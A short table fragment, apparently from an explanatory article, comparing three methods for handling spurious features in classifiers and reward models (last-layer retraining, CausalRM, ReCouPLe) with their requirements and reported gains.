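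| **Last-layer retraining** | Good internal features with bad weights | A balanced dataset | Worst group of bird pictures: 69% to 91% |
| **CausalRM** | Unnamed spurious features | No list of features, but a more complex training method | A planted phrase cost 1.7 points of accuracy instead of 11.4 |
| **Stated reasons (ReCouPLe)** | Choices with several possible explanations | Raters' honest reasons | Up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy in simulated robot tasks |
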